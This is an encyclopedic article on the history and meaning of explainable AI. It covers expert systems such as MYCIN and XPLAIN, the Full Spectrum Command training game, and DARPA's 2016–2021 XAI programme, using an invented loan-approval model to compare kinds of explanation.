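# Explainable AI: where the term came from, and whether its users share a definition of explanation

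## What an explanation of an AI decision could be

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is research and practice aimed at making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The phrase became the name of a field after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it for a programme in 2016. Machine-learning researchers use it, as do researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people work with computers) and people who write and apply law. A related term, interpretability, often means how well a person can understand how a model works, though some authors use it as a synonym for explainability. People disagree about what counts as explainable AI, and much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is.

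### What a trained model is

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a loan application into a score. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure for producing one. Researchers choose the general form of the function and leave many numbers in it open. In a neural network, the form behind most current AI systems, these numbers are mostly weights. Each unit of the network, called a neuron, multiplies each signal it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The researchers then supply examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A learning algorithm measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on average,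 and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. If the network also does well on separate examples not used in training, it usually goes into use.

This procedure is not mysterious, and students in a first machine-learning class often have to program it themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. The system it produces is harder to understand. Kimi K3 is a language model (a system that produces text) whose makers released all of its weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Anyone can download these numbers, but reading them at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and would not reveal why the model chose one word over another. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of such systems as "vast matrices of billions of numbers"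 and concedes that nobody knows, at a precise level, why they make the choices they do.

A model can be hard to understand even when every number in it is visible. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) takes a useful distinction from the philosopher Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible if someone could in principle work out what each relation between its parts means, and fathomable if a person can grasp its decision logic as a whole. Large neural networks are tractable by design but not fathomable. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) goes further and treats the values of a network's parameters as undisputed facts that themselves need explaining, which implies that publishing the weights does not explain the model.

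People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites three sources of this opacity that Burrell identified in 2016: the system's scale and complexity, the observer's technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Disclosure can remove secrecy and education can reduce technical illiteracy, but neither helps much with scale.

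In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons, even in large models, can be understood individually. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job, and reports similar results for Kimi K3. Meanwhile, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which once focused mainly on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, now gives more weight to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Even if Cammarata is right, a catalogue of understandable neurons would not be enough to answer a person who asks about one decision, because somebody would still have to choose which neurons to cite, and on what grounds.

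### A loan model small enough to check

That problem of choice does not depend on size. Consider an invented lender whose model has only two inputs. H is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 if not; S is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not. The model computes

score = 40 + 20H + 10S + 20HS

and the lender approves any application that scores 55 or more. There are only four kinds of applicant.

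| Applicant | H | S | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 40 | Refused |
| High income only | 1 | 0 | 60 | Approved |
| Steady job only | 0 | 1 | 50 | Refused |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approved |

The last term of the formula, 20HS, adds 20 points only when someone has both a high income and a steady job. A steady job therefore adds 10 points for someone without a high income and 30 points for someone with one.

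An applicant with neither scores 40 and receives a refusal. The applicant asks: "Why was I refused?"

The lender's short table is an interpretable model, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a result without a separate explanation. Even so, the lender could explain the refusal of a loan in at least four ways. It could provide a record of the steps the model took. It could give each input a number for its share in the result, which machine-learning researchers call feature attribution. It could compare the applicant with someone who got the loan and identify the difference that changed the result. Or it could give reasons that the applicant can contest, which may mean defending the rule as well as reporting it. All four explanations can be honest, but they are not interchangeable.

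### The four parts of an explanation

It is easier to see why they differ if we divide an explanation into four parts: what it explains, what does the explaining, who receives it and what it is for. Philosophers of science named the first two. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes the explanandum as the fact or event to be explained, and the explanans as the set of facts that somebody assembles to explain it. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calls the four parts topic, instrument, stakeholder and goal, and uses a loan applicant as a test case.

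It is easy to explain the wrong thing, because "Why was I refused?" could be about the verdict, the score of 40, the formula, or the lender's decision to set the threshold at 55. The choice matters even in this example, where a steady job always raises the score but never changes the verdict. Applicants without a high income fall short of 55 with or without a steady job, and applicants with a high income clear it either way. An explanation of the score therefore has to mention the job, but an explanation of the verdict can leave it out. Someone might also ask why training would give income a weight of 20 and not 15, which is a question about learning. Stein and Raidl distinguish this from questions about predictions, and argue that even designers with full access to the training process may be unable to answer it for a neural network. Or someone might ask whether people without high incomes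 really do repay less often, which is a question about the world rather than the model.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what can explain a fact. In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim published what many regard as the first theory of explanation. Its central idea was that to explain a fact is to derive it from general laws and particular circumstances. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five families of rival theories developed since, partly because critics consider the original fatally flawed. By a standard analogous to Hempel and Oppenheim's, the loan formula and the applicant's two zeros explain the refusal completely, since the refusal follows from them. But a full run of Kimi K3's arithmetic also entails its output, and that derivation would help nobody understand it, so derivation alone seems too weak a requirement. According to *Dear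 XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023), the dominant later accounts are causal, meaning that whatever explains an outcome must have made a difference to it.

The explanans need not come from the model. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses the running example of a smart-home phone app that explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. Much of explainable AI works this way. In a post-hoc explanation, a separate method produces an account of a trained model that people cannot follow directly. Because the account comes from a separate system, it can be clear but wrong.

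Buchholz borrows a list of people who might receive an explanation from Tomsett and colleagues: those who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its help, those whom the decisions affect, and those whose data went into training. A description of internal processing is of little use to an applicant with no technical background. But the receiver's role alone does not determine what needs explaining. Buchholz imagines an applicant with a real interest in machine learning, who wants to know both why the application failed and how the system works inside. These two explananda call for different instruments.

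The purpose of an explanation depends on who receives it, and *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) gives the standard examples. The subject of a decision may want to contest it or get a better one, a developer wants to find faults, and an auditor has to judge whether the model is ready for use. Freiesleben and König show that these purposes can conflict even for a single receiver. Suppose that the lender's model also used age. Telling the applicant that a younger person would have got the loan is useless as advice, because the applicant can't become younger, but it may be the most valuable thing the lender could disclose to support a complaint of discrimination.

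They also warn against confusing explanation with justification. An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. "Applicants with low incomes often struggle to repay" might justify the refusal, but whether it also explains the refusal depends on how the model arrived at the score. A lender could offer the sentence sincerely without having checked how the model did so.

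The literature divides over whether the receiver and the purpose belong in the definition of an explanation or only in the judgment of whether an explanation is good. Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to the understanding of a representative of some target group, in a context and with a goal. A widely used definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise opens with "Given an audience". Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon, which they think conceptual and formal analysis can answer, from the question of which explanations are good for a specific person, which requires studies with people. A correct account that its audience cannot follow at all is not an explanation under the first approach, but it may well be one under the second, though a bad one for that audience. Buchholz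 avoids the issue by using "explanations" for whatever XAI techniques produce, whether or not it really is an explanation.

### Three levels of agreement

Because of this division, it is risky to ask only whether the users of "explainable AI" agree. They might agree on the word, on what it refers to, or on how to test whether an explanation succeeds. Each community is judged below on all three.

People can agree to require an explanation and still mean different things by the word. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) classes "interpretability" among what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together, and warns that papers apparently in dialogue may be using the word for different concepts. "Explanation" is used in much the same way. A developer at the lender and an official who supervises it could together write a requirement that every refused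 applicant receive an explanation, while the developer pictured a number for each input and the official pictured reasons the applicant could dispute.

Even if the developer and the official also agreed that an explanation is a number for each input, they could disagree about how to test it. The developer might check the numbers for faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what the model computes. The official might ask applicants whether the numbers made sense to them, which is closer to testing plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The same numbers could pass one test and fail the other. The levels of agreement don't always come in this order, since two people could accept the same test, such as whether applicants go on to make better decisions, but favor different kinds of explanation as the way to pass it.

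Disputes over how to test explanations may really be disputes about what an explanation is. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) makes the same argument about debates over how to measure fairness. If so, a better measure will not end the dispute. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish definitions from evaluation, but insist that progress on one depends on the other, because failures of evaluation often reflect poorly specified goals.

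Palacio and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared definition matters even if the methods are useful. Their example is research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Researchers in that field proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack or what an attacker could know, and others soon showed that many of the defences were ineffective. Differences of meaning need not be a defect, however. Sociologists of technology use the term interpretive flexibility for the way one artifact or concept can mean different things to different social groups, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) applies it to the transparency of generative AI. One meaning may eventually prevail, a process these sociologists call closure. According to the paper, whether closure is inevitable or even possible for generative AI is still an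 open empirical question.

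## From expert systems to a training game: explanation before 2016 and the first "explainable AI"

Some forty years before DARPA adopted the phrase "explainable AI", researchers were building programs that could answer questions about their own conclusions. These programs, called expert systems, stored the knowledge of human specialists, usually as a long list of if-then rules, and applied it to individual cases. People wrote the rules by hand, so an expert system was more like the lender's table than like a neural network. Anyone who knew the notation could read it, but it still proved hard to explain.

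### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. Each conclusion had a number, 0.8 in this case, indicating how firmly to believe it if the conditions definitely held.

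The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and checked their conditions. If it had no value for a condition, finding that value became a new goal, and the program either tried further rules or prompted the physician to enter it.

Explanation began in the project as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the team, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the program's question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another called HOW.

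Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation that shows WHY and HOW in use. When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The physician types WHY again, and learns that another rule uses the category to work out the organism's identity. HOW works in the opposite direction, from a finding back to its source. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that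 the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When asked the same about the organism being gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

To produce these answers, MYCIN recorded the consultation as a tree. Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal and HOW moved down. The rules used only 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template with blanks, so nobody had to write a separate explanation for every rule.

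Such an explanation is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program builds it from the rules it has just applied. By 1990, almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had copied the method. But Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough provided that the information in them adequately shows why the program took an action.

The team's retrospective gives five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It also reports a survey of 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer system that gives clinical advice. The survey establishes what physicians wanted, not whether explanations improved their decisions. Persuasion is the most awkward of the five reasons, because a persuasive explanation is useful when the advice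 is right but harmful when it is wrong. The team argued for it on the grounds that physicians are legally and morally responsible for acting on advice, and so must understand it and sometimes be persuaded of it.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanation facility, discovered its limits when he tried to teach with it. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the assumption that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey reports his surprise at how little the facility could do for a student.

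One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The rule existed because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. The program contained none of this reasoning. A student who asked about the rule could see it in English and learn which goal it served, but could not learn why it was a good rule.

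The order of MYCIN's questions raised a different problem. The program considered whether an infection was meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial. Whoever wrote the rule had chosen that order as part of a sensible diagnostic strategy, but had recorded only the order. Elsewhere the order reflected no strategy, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. So the true answer to "Why did you consider this hypothesis before that one?" was often of no medical interest, and a student who took the sequence as a lesson in diagnosis would have learned something false.

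Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not evidence of anything. One rule began by requiring that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it looked like a medical risk factor. Clancey argued that the uniform if-then format hid these differences in function. MYCIN's knowledge base also did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

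Clancey considered adding the missing causes to MYCIN's rules, so that it would reason from tetracycline to bone to teeth, but he found the idea unpromising. Physicians infer many steps in the course of a disease, such as how an organism reached the brain, from the diagnosis and cannot check them beforehand. Experienced physicians skip these steps, and when Clancey's group asked them to justify rules they followed every day, they very often couldn't. A program that had to work through every causal step would be slow to reach a diagnosis. The knowledge needed to understand a rule is therefore partly separate from the knowledge that makes it work.

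The story about teeth gives a true medical reason and answers the student's question, but it does not describe anything that MYCIN computed. In Freiesleben and König's terms, it justifies the rule, whereas the printout of the rule explains the program's output. Clancey used "justify" and "explain" as synonyms, with the emphasis on making something clear.

It was also unclear how much of the reason to give. A causal account can always go a level deeper, and an account of how tetracycline blackens teeth soon reaches the chemistry of bonding. Clancey suggested that people stop asking when an account connects with something they already know. Few readers, for example, want to hear why black teeth are undesirable. By that standard, an explanation can succeed without being correct. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing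 bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited this picture, but it was still a good way to remember the rule.

Clancey later recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and decided it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

### Programs that kept their design reasoning

At about the same time, William Swartout was working on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in only slightly larger amounts. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) sorts their questions into three kinds. Some were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target dose. Some asked for a justification, such as why the dose should be temporarily reduced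 for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Others arose because users were unsure what the program was asking. One user, asked "Is the renal function stable?", could not tell whether "stable" included kidney function that was abnormal but not getting worse.

The existing program could answer only the questions about method, and it answered them clumsily. Like MYCIN, it translated its own code into English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it printed that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping that a physician would never think about, and the printout never stated plainly that the program would lower the dose.

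Swartout compared the gap to baking. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can likewise perform well with no record of the reasoning behind its steps. The programmers knew that reasoning when they wrote the code but left it out because the code ran without it. They could have typed explanations in by hand, but such text can stop matching the program when somebody changes one and forgets to update the other.

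In XPLAIN, a computer wrote the advisory program and kept a record of how it did so. To write the program, the computer drew on two stores of knowledge. One held facts, for example that too much calcium or too little potassium in the blood increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does the same, and the combined effect can be a fatal rhythm. The other store held general principles of treatment. One was, roughly, that if a finding in the patient makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

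Given the goal of anticipating toxicity, the program-writer searched the facts for findings that fitted the principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a step to check for each, and continued until every step was a basic operation the computer could carry out. The record of this process linked every line of the finished program to the principle and the facts behind it. When a physician now asked why the program requested the potassium level, it replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity, described how low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, and concluded that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the next question was about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity.

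Swartout argues for the new explanations by comparing them with the old ones, and the improvement is easy to see. XPLAIN did not address the third kind of question, where the user and the program understand a term differently. Its more interesting achievement was to combine explanation with justification, because the reasons it gave for a step were both good medical reasons and the actual reasons the program contained that step. This depends on deriving the program from stated principles, which does not happen when a neural network is trained.

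The next project already had "explainable" in its name. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) proposed capturing the knowledge that goes into a system's design and using it for both explanation and maintenance. *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore) describes the resulting framework, Explainable Expert Systems, as part of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, so the agency funded "explainable" systems a generation before it popularized the word.

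The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, attributes poor explanations to three flaws in earlier systems. Their rules mixed different kinds of knowledge, they kept no record of their design, and they could explain each thing in only one way. The project's demonstration program advised people on improving LISP code, for example by replacing the instruction SETQ with SETF. A conventional expert system would have contained that replacement as a bare rule. The new one could add that SETF works on a wider range of variables, which makes a program easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree, but argues that the rationale is especially important to them, since they can use it to decide whether to reject the recommendation.

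The project also treated explanation as a conversation. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes how the software planned each answer to have a particular effect on the user, such as persuading the user to make the replacement. It consulted a record of what the user already knew, and defined "generalized variable" for someone who had not met the term. It also stored the plan so that it could try a different approach if the user did not understand.

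Moore and Paris list nine requirements for an explanation facility. The first is fidelity, an older name for faithfulness. They conclude that the facility must build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems, not from templates or prepared text, because nobody can guarantee that these will still match the system after it changes. The facility also needs access to several kinds of knowledge, including definitions, facts about the subject and a history of the run. Four requirements concern the user. Explanations should be natural, respond to follow-up questions, come in alternative versions, and take account of the user's knowledge and goals. The remaining three requirements are that the facility be easy to extend, easy to move to other subjects, and able to learn from experience.

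In 1993 Swartout and Moore published a shorter list of five criteria, again starting with fidelity. The others were understandability, sufficiency (the system must know enough to answer people's questions), low construction overhead, and efficiency (explanation should not slow the system down). So by the early 1990s one research group had written down most of what later authors would ask of an explanation, including its truth and its effect on the listener. The 1991 list is based on studies of how people explain things and on experience building systems. It sets goals for designers but gives outsiders no way to measure whether an explanation meets them.

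### Full Spectrum Command and the name "Explainable AI"

The earliest documented use of "Explainable AI (XAI)" is in a paper about a computer game, Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies and the developer Quicksilver Software built the game, Full Spectrum Command, to train US Army officers. DARPA later cited the paper, and Word Spy, a website that records new words, gives a sentence from it as the earliest citation for the term. An earlier use may exist, since the Army received the finished software in February 2003, more than a year before the conference paper, and a 1985 title already contained both "explainable" and "expert systems".

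In Full Spectrum Command, the player was a captain in charge of about 120 soldiers fighting in a town. The player gave each platoon a task, watched the mission from the captain's position on the ground, issued new orders as things went wrong, and finally reviewed a recording with an instructor. The software broke orders into smaller tasks. To clear a building, for example, it split the platoon into a squad that secured the perimeter and a group that made the assault. It then divided the assault by floor, and each floor by room, until individual soldiers had positions. A separate part of the software handled reflexes such as taking cover.

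A player could therefore give one order and see dozens of soldiers do things no one had told them to do. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would conclude their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own failures. Ideally, an explanation would let the player trace the reasoning from the order, through the system's knowledge and inference, to the behaviour on the screen. The researchers name MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems among their inspirations.

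Another was Debrief, a system that W. Lewis Johnson described in 1994 for simulated fighter pilots. Debrief stored the simulated pilot's state during a mission. Afterwards it could recall a moment, change one feature of the situation at a time, and test whether the pilot's next decision changed. It gave the features that changed the decision as the explanation. For the refused loan applicant, the same procedure would pick out income and not the job. This is similar to what researchers later called contrastive explanation.

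Full Spectrum Command kept Debrief's idea of a log and dropped the experiments. During a mission, which lasted between half an hour and two hours, the game recorded each shot, each new or altered unit and each new or updated task, for a total of thousands or tens of thousands of entries. In the review afterwards, the explanation software marked key events on a timeline, such as a soldier's death or a platoon's first contact with the enemy. The player could also click on any friendly soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the soldier's platoon. There were five:

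- What is the platoon's mission?
- What is the platoon's mission status?
- How is the platoon task organized?
- How many soldiers are in the platoon?
- What is the platoon's ammo status?

The software filled in a prepared English sentence with details from the log. When asked about the mission, for example, it might answer that the platoon was clearing a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and making the assault. Users could only choose questions from a fixed menu, so the system could always answer.

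None of the five questions begins with "why". The answer about the mission connects an order to the smaller tasks that follow from it, which is part of the chain of reasoning van Lent and colleagues had in mind. The answer about ammunition is a status report. The first system called "Explainable AI" explained rather little by the standard of the causal theories of explanation, which require an explanation to show what made a difference to an outcome.

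Early versions of the system also answered questions about squads and fire teams, the smaller units that carried out the platoon's work. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep the player's attention on platoons, which a captain commands directly, and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The programmers had departed from the doctrine in places because military experts disagreed about how to interpret it and the development schedule was tight. Nobody could spot these departures from the soldiers' movements alone, only from the system's descriptions of what the soldiers were doing.

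These explanations were accurate, and they revealed a real flaw. MYCIN's builders valued explanations that did this because they helped with debugging. But an officer in training needs to learn doctrine, and an accurate explanation of behaviour that departs from doctrine gets in the way of that. The game's makers therefore had a reason to withhold such explanations.

Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which Clancey would have recognised. The task was written so that a platoon secures the perimeter before it assaults a building, but the system held no information about why. It could not answer a trainee who asked, "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", which is surely one of the first things a trainee should ask. The paper's most promising remedy, essentially Swartout's, is for software to derive the soldiers' behaviour from first principles,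 so that it could retrace the derivation to explain why.

The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, but the results included nothing about the explanation feature, so it remained unknown whether the explanations helped anyone. Of the soldiers, 60% thought the game had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. Some 88% rated its "fidelity", meaning its realism rather than the accuracy of its explanations, excellent or adequate. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate evaluation to find out whether the explanation feature met users' needs.

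The institute later developed a version that could work with different simulations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues show a student using it to investigate a death. An enemy soldier named Gligoric is unhurt at one point in the recording but later reports having been killed in action. The student then turns to a Private Evans, rewinds, and asks what Evans is shooting at. The system supplies the facts, but the student has to think of the right questions and draw the conclusion. Answering "why" was still "a significant technological challenge", according to Lane and colleagues. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the simulations, whose designers typically aimed for satisfactory behaviour and did not explicitly consider questioning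 the simulated soldiers afterwards.

The meaning of the term has changed since then. Word Spy now defines explainable AI as a form of AI based on machine learning, but the system in its earliest citation followed a hierarchy of tasks that people had written.

### The same problems under other names

Few people outside this small circle called their work explainable AI, though many were doing something similar, using terms that varied with the application. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) includes expert systems, machine learning and recommender systems in the field's history.

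Researchers in human-computer interaction wrote about "explanation facilities", and some already doubted that everyone meant the same thing by explanation. A main aim of *Explanation facilities and interactive systems*, a paper from the early 1990s, is to identify what people mean by the word. In a survey from the same period, Southwick separates explaining a system's reasoning from scientific explanation, which is close to the difference between MYCIN's printout and the story about teeth.

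In ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects and surroundings, the usual word was "intelligibility". A phone or a room that responds to sensor data may act without any command, and its user may not know why. Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied which questions people ask of such systems, including "why" and "why not", and what they learn from the answers. In an experiment they published with Daniel Avrahami in 2009, participants who were given explanations of why a system had acted understood it better and trusted it more. Full Spectrum Command's explanations had not been tested on users in this way. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) dealt with similar surroundings under the name "ambient intelligence", and started from the different goals that a user might have in wanting an explanation.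 A workshop on explanation at the *20th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence ECAI 2012* (2012) included papers on smart environments, the Semantic Web and mobile devices.

Explanations served other purposes in recommender systems, which suggest products or other items to a user. McSherry (2005) discussed systems that ask a customer a few questions before recommending something. Such a system can justify stopping early by showing that the customer's other preferences could not change the result. It can also justify a question by showing how the answer would separate the remaining candidates. This second kind of explanation resembles MYCIN's response to WHY, but it refers to the customer's remaining choices instead of a rule.

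Rule extraction, another line of work from the 1990s, comes closest to what machine-learning researchers would later mean by explainable AI. Researchers took a trained neural network that nobody could read and looked for a set of if-then rules that behaved the same way, an approach now called post-hoc explanation. Unlike the expert-system builders, who had rules but lacked the reasons for them, these researchers had to extract their rules, and so had to ask how well the rules matched the network.

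Researchers called the match "fidelity", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, finds the word used for correctness, for completeness and for both. One definition, which it traces to work by Andrews and colleagues in 1995, requires an explanation to capture all the information in the model. A rule can match every verdict and still fail this requirement. Suppose the lender's formula were hidden inside a network, and someone extracted the rule "approve every applicant with a high income". The rule gives the right verdict for all four kinds of applicant, but it omits the scores and the steady job. If the lender lowered the threshold from 55 to 50, an applicant with only a steady job would get the loan, and the rule would wrongly predict a refusal.

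## How a US defence programme made the phrase the name of a field, 2015 to 2021

In 2015, researchers who wanted computers to explain their conclusions still used several names for their work, and the neural networks that most needed explaining were improving fast. DARPA began planning a programme on the problem that year. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by people who ran the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recall that neural networks had made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and that the press was speculating about superintelligence. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers, then published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

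### What DARPA asked for

In the call, DARPA described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print their steps. They were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, and the machine-learning methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. The agency cited work on MYCIN, Explainable Expert Systems and Full Spectrum Command, but left out Clancey's finding that a printout of the steps could be of little use to its reader. David Gunning, who managed the programme until 2019, and David Aha, who led its evaluation team, made that point later in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), conceding that merely summarising a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

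The stated aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" matters because an explanation that increased trust in a bad system would be a failure. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind: an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions. Both can ignore the system, but the programme's intended audience did not include people who cannot, such as refused loan applicants.

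Gunning and Aha give DARPA's definition of explainable AI: systems that "can explain their rationale to a human user", characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This is a demanding standard, because a system must explain three different things. If a lender's system gave an accurate reason for every refusal, but loan officers could not tell which applicants it tended to misjudge, it would satisfy the first part of this definition but not the second.

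"Rationale" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either an explanation or a justification in Freiesleben and König's sense, and DARPA did not separate the two. The day after the call, Gunning presented the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to prospective applicants, and a diagram in them shows the system providing an explanation that "justifies" its recommendation.

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems more understandable through effective explanations, and because the programme's researchers were interested in how people explain things to one another. A model can be interpretable without anyone explaining it, as the lender's short table is, but DARPA's choice of word emphasised the exchange between system and user.

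### Three challenges and three kinds of model

DARPA divided the work into three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the interface that presents explanations to users, and understanding the psychology of effective explanations. It proposed three strategies for the first challenge and let applicants combine them or suggest others.

DARPA called one strategy deep explanation. Researchers would alter a neural network so that it learned features people could recognise, or train a second network to put explanations into words. Gunning's progress slides of November 2017, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include a photograph that a system labels as a downy woodpecker, citing the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. DARPA noted in the call that one could train a second network to produce such sentences without first identifying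 which features the original network had used. The sentence could therefore describe the bird correctly but misstate how the network had identified it.

Another strategy was to use methods that learn interpretable models, with a structure people can follow from the start. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, a method for learning compact models made of rules.

Under the third strategy, model induction, researchers would treat a finished model as a black box, experiment with its inputs, and infer a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. DARPA's example was LIME, a method from earlier in 2016. The rule extraction of the 1990s had much the same aim. DARPA also suggested that more advanced versions might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Plausibility was a looser standard than the fidelity that Moore and Paris required in 1991.

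### The chart of accuracy against explainability

Gunning's slides of August 2016 also contained a chart that became well known. It showed machine-learning methods arranged by prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning was high in accuracy and low in explainability. Decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, were low in accuracy and high in explainability. The programme aimed to move methods towards the corner where both were high.

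The chart's label "Explainability (notional)" meant that the positions were illustrative. DARPA had no scale for comparing the explainability of a decision tree and a neural network, and its call described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right. Yet the call also stated as fact that there was "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The chart is best read as an illustration of that belief, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later disputed.

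The programme's managers became less sure that there was a tension between explainability and performance. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" one. By the end of the programme, Gunning and colleagues reported evidence that explainability can improve performance, perhaps because training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from.

Turek, the manager who took over from Gunning, gives a related example in the slides *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used a technique developed for explanation to check a classifier's first guess about an image. The technique compared the evidence behind the guess with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training, and could correct the guess if the two did not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs,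 from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These are modest gains on one kind of task, but they show that a method built for explanation need not reduce accuracy. The accuracy figures do not measure how explainable the classifier became, and Turek's slides still include the chart labelled "notional".

### Eleven teams to build systems and one to study explanation

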